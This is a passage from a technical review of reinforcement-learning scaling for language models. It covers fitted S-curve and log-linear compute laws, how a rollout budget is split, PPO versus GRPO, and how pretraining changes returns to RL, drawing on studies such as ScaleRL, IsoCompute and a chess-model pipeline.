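The study isn't fully consistent on this division either. Its abstract lists the asynchronous system among the details that mainly affect efficiency, while an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that change the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts loss design and numerical precision mainly under efficiency, which agrees with the leave-one-out tests but not with the first round. It uses the formula as "a reading device rather than a universal law". That seems right for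 comparisons between recipes, because the fitted ceiling summarises how a whole recipe behaved, and no single component adds a fixed number of points. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model did raise the ceiling of the finished recipe.

ScaleRL also had a higher fitted ceiling than the team's own reconstructions of four published recipes, including those of DeepSeek and MiniMax. The reconstruction of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The team made some changes to the recipes to suit its software, so the ranking may not hold for the companies' original systems.

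### The straight-line version

Many researchers fit a simpler formula in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. It follows from the S-curve. Differentiating R with respect to the natural logarithm of C gives a slope of

(A − R₀) × B × q(1 − q)

where q is again the share of the gain made so far. A first-order expansion treats this slope as constant around some reference compute, Cref:

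R(C) ≈ R(Cref) + (A − R₀) × B × q(1 − q) × ln(C/Cref)

with q taken at Cref. This is the log-linear form.

In the earlier example with B = 2, the slope at Cmid is 0.41 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.205, or 14.2 points per doubling. At twice Cmid, the line predicts 54.7% and the curve gives 52.8%. At four times Cmid, the values are 68.9% and 58.6%, and at ten times, they are 87.7% and 60.6%. The line reaches 100% at about 18 times Cmid.

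Between half of Cmid and twice Cmid, though, the two are hard to tell apart. A straight line can stay within 0.7 points of this curve while accuracy rises by almost 25 points, and few benchmarks are precise enough to show a difference that small. A good straight-line fit over a fourfold range of compute is therefore no evidence against a ceiling.

The slope also changes during a run. When the model has made 90% of its total gain, the slope is about a third of its maximum, and at 98% it is less than a tenth. Two runs with the same ceiling and the same B can therefore have very different slopes if one is further along. This also matters for public claims, since some company curves, such as Meta's for its model Muse Spark, are log-linear.

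Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games and then applied RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every correct move. Most of their runs were too short to level off, so they chose to expand the S-curve as above and fit a straight line. They warn that the line is a local approximation and not evidence of unlimited improvement. Their larger models were already starting to level off on one set of easier puzzles.

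### Why an early run hides its ceiling

When C is far below Cmid, the formula simplifies to

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/Cmid)^B

A and Cmid now appear only in the combination (A − R₀)/Cmid^B. If the possible gain, A − R₀, is 50% larger and Cmid^B is also 50% larger, the early part of the curve stays almost the same.

Two runs can have nearly the same accuracy early on even if their ceilings are more than 20 points apart. The earlier example has a ceiling of 61%, with Cmid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 2. A run with the same B, a ceiling of 81.5% and Cmid at 1,225 GPU-hours differs from it by less than 0.1 points at 250 GPU-hours. At 500 GPU-hours, the accuracies are 28.2% for the first run and 28.8% for the second. The match can be closer still if B also varies. More frequent measurements would reduce the noise, but only a longer run would separate the two curves clearly.

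Nobody knows in advance how long that run must be, because Cmid is also unknown. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their smallest models, which had 20 million parameters. Ten of these models, with different amounts of pretraining, had fitted ceilings between 12% and 47%. For the larger models, they estimate that each run would need about ten times more RL compute.

Khatri's team avoided most of this problem by fitting runs that were already well past Cmid. Their 8,000-hour fits for ScaleRL covered about 90% of the eventual gain. The method works well for deciding whether to continue a run whose curve has started to bend. Forecasts made from only the steep part of the curve are less reliable, even though they are needed more.

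### Deriving both curves from the choice of strategy

The S-curve was originally an empirical choice. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Ziheng Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley give a theoretical reason why both the S-curve and the straight line fit. They treat each answer as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. A strategy might be algebraic simplification or a search through all cases. RL can improve both steps, but for the scaling argument they assume that execution has stopped improving and only the choice of strategy still changes.

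Consider a single training problem, and let u be the probability that the model picks a strategy that works. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is very small, u follows approximately

du/dC = k × u²(1 − u)²

where k is a constant and training time stands in for compute. The factor u(1 − u) appears twice, for different reasons. Training separates good strategies from bad ones fastest when the model uses both about equally often, much as a group of rollouts teaches most when its results are mixed. In addition, a given change in the network's raw scores shifts a probability most when that probability is near 50%.

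Progress is therefore slow when working strategies are rare, fast in the middle, and slow again when the model nearly always picks one. The log-odds of picking those same strategies on other problems change in proportion, with a ratio that depends on how similarly the model represents the problems. Over a limited range of u, the average curve for a benchmark is close to both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute.

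The proofs bound the error of each approximation by a multiple of the square of the range, so halving the range cuts the bound to about a quarter. The main text gives bounds below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points. But the bounds are larger in an appendix example where u rises from 65% to 95% on a closely similar problem, at 4.9 points for the S-curve and 1.75 for the straight line.

The equation also implies that B changes during training. If u starts at 10%, the B that matches the solution locally is about 2.0 when u reaches 30%, 3.5 at 70% and 2.4 at 90%, and then falls towards 1. An S-curve fitted to the middle of such a run would predict the last few points of improvement too early.

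This derivation relies on strong assumptions, including one training problem and frozen execution. It explains why two simple formulas fit so many runs, but gives no way to calculate a real model's ceiling in advance.

### A test on other benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues then tested both formulas on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the GPU-hours because rollouts grew longer. The benchmarks were MATH500 and two years of the AIME competition for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding, and ACPBench for planning.

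Up to step 200, the straight line and the S-curve each explained roughly 85% to 99% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. After that, neither was consistently more accurate. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, even though it had the steeper line on all five benchmarks during the fitting period. The S-curve predicted the mixed run's later scores better on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench.

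The average across benchmarks moved more smoothly than some of the individual scores and was easier to forecast than coding or planning alone.

The fitted ceilings were much less trustworthy than the forecasts. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on MATH500 was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. The fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was also 100%, with Cmid at more than a million GPU-hours, although the score had risen only from 29.4% to 35.3%. Khatri's search for a ceiling stopped at 80%, so it could not have produced such obvious warning signs.

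The fitted ceiling also depended on the unit of compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, it was 48.5% with compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute in training steps, even though both fits used the same scores. The paper cautions against reading these numbers as long-run limits, and the difference of more than ten points between two reasonable units supports that caution.

Khatri's team measured accuracy on held-out problems from the same source as the training set because this measure is smoother and easier to predict. But it can hide a failure to transfer to other problems. In their runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while accuracy on the held-out problems was still rising.

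### Later uses of the curve

Other groups have applied the S-curve to different models and measures. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses it for theorem proving, measuring compute by the number of model generations. The fits stayed stable when the researchers removed the last 10% to 30% of the data, and the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when they randomly dropped half the points. They use the fits as an extra measure, not a replacement for long runs. Their curve tracks the share of training theorems solved at least once. That share can't fall, so its curve should be smoother than one for single-attempt accuracy on new problems.

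Khatri and colleagues also trained one model on both mathematics and coding, and their results suggest that each subject may need its own curve. The fitted ceilings were similar, at 59.5% for mathematics and 61.5% for coding, but B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for coding. At ten times its own Cmid, the mathematics curve has reached 99% of its total gain and the coding curve about 92%.

The formulas for all of these curves also omit the supply of training problems. The 100,000-hour run kept reusing one set of problems and dropped those that had become easy. Its 64.5% ceiling could be due to the model, the recipe, or how little the model had left to learn from those problems. The study did not repeat the long run with a larger set, so its results can't separate these explanations.

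The accuracy that RL reaches also depends on the model it starts from. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted the S-curve to RL runs on Qwen2.5-7B, measuring average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. RL applied directly to the base model quickly reached about 71.5%, and its best fitted ceiling was 74.3%. Training the same base model to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 76.9% without any RL, and adding RL afterward improved it further.

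The comparison is uneven, because the imitation data contained up to 889,000 solutions from a stronger model, while the direct RL runs used about 37,000 problems. It still shows that a fitted ceiling applies only to one training route, since the same network trained another way scored above the limit predicted for infinite RL compute.

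## Dividing a reinforcement learning budget

The curves so far treat RL compute as a single quantity, but a developer has to decide what to spend it on. The number of rollouts in a run is

C = P × n × M

where P is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of rollouts per problem and M is the number of update steps. Multiplying C by the average length of a rollout gives the number of tokens the model must generate, so longer answers compete for the same budget.

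Here are two ways to spend 1,048,576 rollouts on a set of 6,000 problems:

| | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per batch | 128 | 32 |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 | 128 |
| Update steps | 1,024 | 256 |
| Passes through the problem set | 22 | 1.4 |
| Chance of a mixed group at a 1% pass rate | 8% | 72% |

If the model solved every problem 1% of the time and never improved, both runs would produce about 10,500 correct rollouts. Each update would contain about 10 of them with small groups and about 41 with large groups. But the model does improve, and the small-group run makes more updates, so its later rollouts come from a better model. The large-group run has less noisy updates and repeats its problems less.

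### More rollouts per problem as the budget grows

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find which split works best at each budget. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved each of the 6,000 easy problems 30% to 60% of the time, and each of the 5,000 hard ones at most once in 16 attempts. The team varied n from 8 to 2,048 and P from 32 to 1,024, and measured accuracy on 300 held-out problems from each set.

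For each value of n, they fitted an S-curve of accuracy against the number of rollouts. The best n at a given budget was the one with the highest curve. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups improved more slowly at first but for longer. The best n therefore rose with the budget, at first roughly as a power law, and then stopped rising. Its logarithm followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute.

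On the easy problems, the best number of rollouts per problem, n, stopped rising at 512, and 2,048 did no better. On the hard problems, it stopped rising at a lower value, and using 512 reduced final accuracy. The limit also depended on the amount of data. When the team cut the easy set to 500 problems, the best n stopped rising at 256, and runs with 512 overfitted.

Larger groups also did better at high budgets on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, but the best size differed, so the specific sizes don't carry over to other models. Cheng and colleagues measured the budget in rollouts because nobody knows in advance how long a model's answers will become. When they measured it in tokens instead, the best group size followed almost the same curve.

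### Reliability on easy problems, discovery on hard ones

Large groups helped for different reasons on the easy and hard problems. The team tracked coverage by how often at least one of four attempts succeeded, and reliability by how often all four did. On easy problems, improving reliability took larger groups than improving coverage, because the model could already find a correct answer and the extra rollouts helped it do so consistently. On hard problems, improving coverage took the larger groups, because a small group often contained no correct rollout.

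But giving hard problems more rollouts isn't always best. With a fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer updates, and many of the extra rollouts go to problems that the model still can't solve. Smaller groups let it improve further on problems where it already has some success. On problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128, larger groups improved coverage but lowered average accuracy.

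Cheng and colleagues also found that problems interfere with each other. In theory, a model trained on only one problem would benefit more from extra updates than from larger groups. With thousands of problems, an update that helps on one can hurt on another. The model's pass rate on some easy problems fell from at least 30% to near zero during training. At equal compute, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly than groups of 8.

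### When the split hardly matters

Khatri and colleagues got a different result when they held the batch at 768 rollouts and changed only how many went to each problem. The table gives the fitted curves for those runs, along with their tests of batch size and answer length. The last column is calculated from the fitted parameters.

| Run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain | Share of gain at 4,000 GPU-hours |
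|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL: batch of 768, 16 rollouts per problem, 14,000 tokens | 61.0% | 2,542 | 70% |
| 8 rollouts per problem | 58.5% | 2,542 | 75% |
| 24 rollouts per problem | 59.0% | 3,054 | 65% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 59.5% | 2,936 | 65% |
| Batch of 512 | 60.5% | 2,818 | 65% |
| Batch of 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 15% |
| 32,000-token answers | 64.5% | 11,272 | 12% |

Going from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem changed the ceiling by at most 2.5 points, in no consistent direction. That is barely more than the study's two-point margin of error.

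Batch size is a better explanation for the disagreement than total budget, which probably isn't the cause. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours at this batch size generates roughly nine million rollouts, and the IsoCompute budgets also run to millions. But in the main IsoCompute comparison, every batch had 32 problems, so raising n from 8 to 512 also raised the batch from 256 rollouts to 16,384. Some of the benefit credited to larger groups may have come from larger batches.

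That can't explain all of the increase, though, because when Cheng and colleagues held the total batch fixed, for example at 8,192 rollouts, the best n on easy problems still rose with the number of steps. On hard problems, the best n went up and down. Some of that variation may be noise, since 300 problems with four attempts each give a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, and changing n moved accuracy on the hard set by only 3.1%.

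Khatri's team also tested a much narrower range of rollouts per problem. A batch of 768 rollouts could hold only one complete group of 512. They thought clearer differences might appear with batches above about 2,000.

Other studies of moderate batches agree with them. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) compared groups of 8 and 16 at two fixed batch sizes and found similar learning curves. However, it counted only rollouts from groups with mixed results, which removes one advantage of large groups. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues) found that most of the noise in an update comes from differences between rollouts of the same problem, so the total number of rollouts matters more than how they are divided among problems.

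A standard formula shows when this should hold. If each problem's baseline (the expected reward that training subtracts) is already known, the noise in an update is

V_between/P + V_within/(P × n)

V_between measures how much the ideal update differs from problem to problem, and V_within measures how much the update varies between rollouts of one problem. With a fixed batch size, the V_within term stays constant, while the V_between term grows as groups get larger because the number of problems, P, shrinks. This growth has little effect while V_within is much larger than V_between and the batch still contains many problems. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tested this with baselines computed in advance and found less noise from one rollout on each problem than from eight rollouts on an eighth as many problems.

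By this measure, large groups have no advantage once the baseline is good. The gains in the IsoCompute experiments must come from other effects, such as better baselines, less repetition or less interference between problems. Those effects were apparently too small to detect at the batch sizes Khatri's team used.

### Slow starts and higher ceilings

Batch size and answer length made a much larger difference in the ScaleRL experiments. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts raised the fitted ceiling by 3.5 points, as did increasing the token limit from about 14,000 to 32,000. Both changes also more than quadrupled the GPU-hours the run needed to reach half its gain.

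At 4,000 GPU-hours, about the length of the team's first-round tests, the two slower runs had made only 15% and 12% of their gains. A developer who compared accuracy at that point would have rejected both changes. If all the runs started between 20% and 40% accuracy, the fitted curves of the two slower runs would cross the standard run's curve after roughly 28,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

Fitting a curve to the short trial wouldn't solve this, because 4,000 GPU-hours is too far below the midpoint of either slower run. Khatri and colleagues correctly forecast that longer answers would do better, but they fitted their curve to half of the full run. Small trials are a poor way to choose between settings that learn at different speeds, though they can still catch unstable recipes.

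The slow start with larger batches may be partly avoidable. Larger batches give less noisy updates, so the developer can raise the learning rate to take bigger steps. Li and colleagues raised it with the square root of the batch size when training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model then learned about as much per rollout across batch sizes from 512 to 8,192 rollouts. Larger batches also kept the chips busier, so the model reached 77% on two years of AIME problems in 8.4 hours with batches of 8,192, compared with 11.9 hours with batches of 1,024.

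There was a limit, since batches of 16,384 and 32,768 needed 60% more rollouts and took at least 14 hours. Failing to adjust the learning rate also slowed training. At a batch size of 2,048, training took 9.5 hours with the adjustment and 16.9 hours without it. Khatri's team lists a single learning rate and mentions no adjustment for batch size, so its runs with larger batches may have learned more slowly than necessary.

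Allowing longer answers makes training more stable because the system cuts off fewer rollouts. But a model trained with a 32,000-token limit can usually write longer answers when tested too, so its higher performance ceiling may come from extra test-time compute as well as better learning.

### Paying for a second network

Another option is to spend part of the budget on a second network, called a critic, that predicts the final reward from each point in a partly written answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in early work on training from human preferences, does this. If the prediction rises after a token, that token gets credit. GRPO credits all tokens in a rollout equally and needs a group of rollouts to compare, while PPO can use one rollout per problem.

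A critic can reduce the noise in each update, but its predictions may be wrong. PPO has a setting that controls how much it relies on these predictions instead of the actual final reward. Relying on them more reduces noise but adds bias. A larger batch also reduces noise but doesn't remove bias.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe this trade-off with a formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 means exactly:

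agreement ≈ c/√(1 + ν/batch size)

Here c is the agreement that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν measures noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 128 rollouts per batch, PPO's agreement is 0.41 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 16,384 rollouts, PPO reaches 0.89 and GRPO reaches 0.94. The two methods have equal agreement at about 5,900 rollouts per batch.

The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, did more than 1,200 training runs. Most trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run. The other 96 runs trained language models, either on mathematics problems or as agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal.

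In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On the terminal tasks, where a rollout could include 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The effect of rollout length was clearer in the control tasks. When pendulum episodes lasted 5 actions, GRPO needed a batch of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic, but it needed a batch of 65,536 when they lasted 200.

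The better choice between PPO and GRPO also changed with the compute budget. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute because it had no critic to train.

These results favour critics when rollouts are scarce and take a lot of compute, but they don't give a batch size at which everyone should switch. The terminal experiments used only one model, trained once per setting. The critics were also given information hidden from the model, such as reference solutions or grading tests, which may have made them unusually accurate. Every run within a setting had the same number of updates, so the study doesn't show whether a small-batch run would catch up if it used the saved compute for more steps.

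### Problems with no correct rollouts

No split of the budget helps much if the model never succeeds. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem with a 0.1% pass rate may need 10,000 rollouts per update for stable training. The paper proposes first training the model to imitate several worked solutions to each unsolved problem, and starting RL only once the model succeeds at least 5% of the time.

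One small demonstration used a competition problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 4,096 times. After training on 50 solutions from a stronger model, the Qwen model solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts. RL with 512 rollouts per step then raised its success rate to 80% in 50 steps, or 25,600 rollouts. RL did not discover the first successful approach by itself, because the 50 solutions came from the stronger model.

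Chen and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts by problem. In a test on ten problems, they compared using 80 rollouts for every problem with using 40 for the easier ones and 160 for the harder ones, keeping the total the same. The uneven split gave a higher pass@16, mostly because of two hard problems that the model failed to learn in the uniform run. The uneven run also trained each difficulty group separately, so the split may not be the only reason for the gain.

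## How pretraining changes the return to reinforcement learning

Each fitted curve so far describes one starting model. A developer planning both pretraining and RL needs to know how the curve changes with the starting model, because compute used for RL could have gone into a larger base model or more pretraining text.

### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran the same GRPO recipe on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used about 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, and repeated each configuration three times. Their measure was the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. They fitted

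log L = E(N) − k(N) × log C

where N is the number of parameters and C is RL compute in operations. E(N) sets the height of the line. The slope k(N), which they call learning efficiency, sets how fast errors fall: ten times more compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). Efficiency itself depends on size:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency. For the base models, one fit gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion, which implies these values:

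| Model size | Learning efficiency k | Fewer errors after ten times more RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |

Increasing model size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raises k by 37%, but a similar proportional increase, from 32 billion to 72 billion, raises it by only 19%. At equal compute, the 32-billion model outperformed the 72-billion one at first because each training step took less compute, so it could take more of them. The evidence that k has a limit is weaker than the evidence that k rises with model size, because only one Qwen2.5 model has more than 32 billion parameters and the formula has a maximum built in.

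A fit to the smaller models predicted the largest one's slope well. Fitting the sizes up to 32 billion parameters implies k = 0.122 for the 72-billion base model, against 0.114 in the table. For the instruction-tuned version, both values are 0.103. But Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N), so the fit forecasts how steeply the 72-billion model's errors would fall but not where they would start, which is also needed to choose a model size.

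The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) above 0.99. Tan and colleagues conclude that the optimisation process, not the architecture of the base model, governs the scaling. The shape of the curves supports this conclusion, but the rates don't, since the fitted efficiency of the 70-billion-parameter Llama is about 0.077, a quarter below that of the instruction-tuned Qwen model of nearly the same size. Different pretraining is an obvious possible cause.

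A straight line in log L also implies that errors eventually vanish, which Khatri's long run showed can be very wrong. An appendix to the Qwen study offers an alternative in which the error rate follows an S-curve down to a floor. Fitted to the first 30% of each run, this curve implies that RL could add at most 7 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 33 for the 32-billion model and 31 for the 72-billion model. These numbers are rough because early data give poor estimates of ceilings. Like the simpler formula, they suggest that extra size helps much less somewhere past 32 billion parameters.

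Tan and colleagues also tested how much repetition hurts by varying the number of distinct problems while keeping the total number of presentations fixed. Showing each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, but showing it 100 times caused clear overfitting. If that carries over to other models, the ten or so passes in most of Khatri's longer runs did little harm.

### The whole pipeline in chess

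Qwen2.5 comes with only one finished pretraining run at each size, so to measure how more pretraining affects RL, researchers have to pretrain the same model for many lengths and run RL from each result. This is far too expensive with large language models. Shen and colleagues did it with the small chess models whose log-linear fits appeared earlier.

Chess suits the study of how pretraining affects reinforcement learning because any game can be written with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, using four tokens per move, and models with only tens of millions of parameters can solve some puzzles. A program can check every move exactly. The researchers also know everything in the model's pretraining data, and they removed any game containing a position used in the later training or tests.

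The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games from Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to imitate worked solutions to 33,000 puzzles. The "reasoning" in these solutions consists only of moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters tried eight first moves and played several continuations of each. The researchers merged the continuations into a tree, wrote out its branches one after another, and ended with the line that a verifier such as the chess engine Stockfish rated best.

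The team then ran RL on about 62,000 other puzzles, with 256 puzzles per step and eight rollouts per puzzle. They used models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations, and trained each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

### A joint law for pretraining and RL

The resulting formula predicts pass@1, written R, on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

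R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L_pt is the pretraining loss on held-out human games, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference compute of 10^20 operations, near the top of the range the runs covered.

When C_RL equals C_ref, the bracket is zero and only f remains. So f is the accuracy a model reaches after 10^20 operations of RL, and it depends only on how well the model predicted human moves beforehand. The fitted version is

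f = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L_pt)

The value of f is 14% at a loss of 0.55 and 24% at a loss of 0.50. The fitted loss has a floor of about 0.41, so no amount of pretraining could raise f above roughly 68%.

The second term, g, is the gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Most measurements come from below the reference point, where the bracket is negative and g determines how far accuracy falls short of f. If f is 24% and g is 0.04, for example, the model would reach 20% after 10^19 operations and 16% after 10^18. Shen and colleagues model g as a constant plus one multiple of log₁₀ T and another of log₁₀ N. In their refits, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. More pretraining therefore raised both the accuracy that RL reached and the gain from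 each tenfold increase in RL compute.

The link between loss and accuracy after RL is very tight. Their rank correlation is −0.93 when the reference point is 10^16 operations and −0.99 when it is 10^20. The slopes are noisier, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and log tokens. To test the complete law, the team left out some runs, refitted it, and predicted what they had left out:

| What the law had to predict | Typical error in pass@1 |
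|---|---|
| One run, given its measured pretraining loss | 1.0 point |
| One run, given only its size and token count | 1.9 points |
| All runs of one size, averaged over the four sizes | 2.4 points |
| All runs of the largest size, 680 million | 4.8 points |
| New runs at 32 and 410 million parameters | 2.3 points |

The errors are root-mean-square values. They look small, but for more than half of the runs in the second row, the predicted curve fitted worse than a flat line at the run's own average. Shen and colleagues answer that many of the runs were nearly flat, so an error of two or three points is enough to make the curve fit worse than the line. That is fair, but it also means the law predicts a run's approximate accuracy much better than its rate of improvement.

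### How much of the budget should go to RL

With a fixed total compute budget, longer pretraining gives RL a better starting model but leaves less compute for RL. Shen and colleagues first looked for the best split among their measured runs. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. At low budgets, starting RL earlier didn't make up for the weaker starting model.

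They then used the law to predict results for splits between pretraining and RL that they had not run, across 13 model sizes. As the total budget grew, larger models became the best choice. RL's share of the budget at the point where each model first became best rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. Within the pretraining budget, the best balance between parameters and tokens did not differ systematically from the Chinchilla-style formula fitted to chess.

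The exact split matters less than these percentages suggest, because a range of shares gives a predicted accuracy within half a point of the best. The upward trend holds despite that uncertainty. It also makes sense, because more games help less and less as the pretraining loss nears its floor, while the log-linear term adds the same amount for every tenfold increase in RL compute. Part of the trend in the extrapolation comes from this asymmetry, since the law limits the gains from pretraining but not those from RL. But the 20-million model showed the same trend in runs the team actually carried out.

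The results above are for pass@1. On pass@16, the 20-million model improved sharply at the start of RL and slowly afterwards, while the larger models stayed flat or got slightly worse. Using compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using it for RL, partly because RL on hard puzzles strengthened some wrong moves along with right ones. The best split therefore depends on how the model will be used. A developer whose users take the first answer should put more compute into RL than one who can generate sixteen answers and check them all.

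### Why the chess percentages don't apply to large models

The frontier search stopped at 10^21 operations. Beam's pretraining alone took more than 3,000 times as many, about 3.3 × 10^24 by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. The law's prediction was already off by almost five points for a model 3.4 times larger than any used to fit it. Because its RL term has no ceiling, extrapolating far enough would eventually allocate far too much compute to RL.

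Extra pretraining data also helps more in chess than in language. The exponent on data in the Chinchilla formula is 0.28 for language, while Shen and colleagues measured 0.68 for chess. Every token they added was about chess, whereas most tokens on the web are unrelated to the mathematics or coding problems used in RL. They present their numbers as describing a controlled setting, not as predictions for language models.

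Two details of the fine-tuning could have affected the comparison between model sizes. Every model trained on traces from the same 200-million-parameter model, so the smallest models imitated a stronger player than themselves and the largest imitated a weaker one. The team also found that it had omitted an intended adjustment for longer sequences, and that correcting this helped small models most.

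RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in operations or GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues count operations, with ten per parameter for each RL rollout token: two to generate it, two to run a reference copy of the model, and six to update the model. If RL used its chips half as efficiently as pretraining, 28% of the operations would take about 44% of the GPU-hours. By Lambert's figures, RL took more than 60% of the GPU-hours that Beam's two stages used together, and we can't tell from the chess law whether that was too much.

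The team did check whether the general pattern holds in text. It pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on a mixture that was 70% mathematics, and took 14 versions trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. It lowered each version's learning rate to zero before fine-tuning, which avoids the mistake in Kaplan's early scaling law. After fine-tuning on about 860,000 worked solutions and up to 3,000 steps of RL, lower pretraining loss again went with higher accuracy, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one model size, and the team didn't test how to split a compute budget.

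### General text and targeted text

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) had already varied every stage of language-model training in *EvoLM*, using more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on educational web pages, continued training on mathematics (a form of mid-training), fine-tuned on worked solutions and finished with RL. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems for models that all had the same mid-training, on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of general text.

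| Model size and general pretraining | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 |
| 1 billion, 160 billion tokens | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 billion, 320 billion tokens | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 |
| 4 billion, 80 billion tokens | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 |
| 4 billion, 160 billion tokens | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 |

Four times more general text barely changed the 1-billion-parameter model's gain from RL, which seems to contradict the chess result, where more pretraining made RL work faster. The effect of mid-training data was much closer to the chess result. As Qi and colleagues added mathematics text at that stage, the gain from RL tended to grow. Without a mathematics stage, RL lowered some scores, including pass@16, below those from fine-tuning alone.

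Shen and colleagues explain the flat part differently. If pretraining loss determines the result after RL, and extra text barely lowers that loss, then extra text should barely help RL. Both explanations could be right. Loss on general web pages probably predicts mathematical skill less well than loss on chess games predicts chess skill, so a law for text may need to use the loss on material similar to the RL tasks.

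In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and applied RL to versions saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, RL could lift accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by RL when the fine-tuning data had one solution per problem. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, however, RL failed with some random seeds, and the headline figures come from the runs that worked.

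On harder competition problems, RL applied directly to this model compared less favorably with fine-tuning, so the team tried two remedies. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text used four times the compute and raised accuracy before and after RL, but the gain from RL was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining used only 20% more compute, and the gain from RL grew substantially.

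That seems to conflict with the Qwen result, in which larger models learned faster, but the larger model here was pretrained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, below even Chinchilla's ratio of 20. In the *EvoLM* table, the 4-billion-parameter model gained less from RL than the small one after 80 billion tokens of pretraining, but more after 160 billion. Larger size may help RL only once a model has been pretrained on enough text to benefit from it, as every released Qwen model has.

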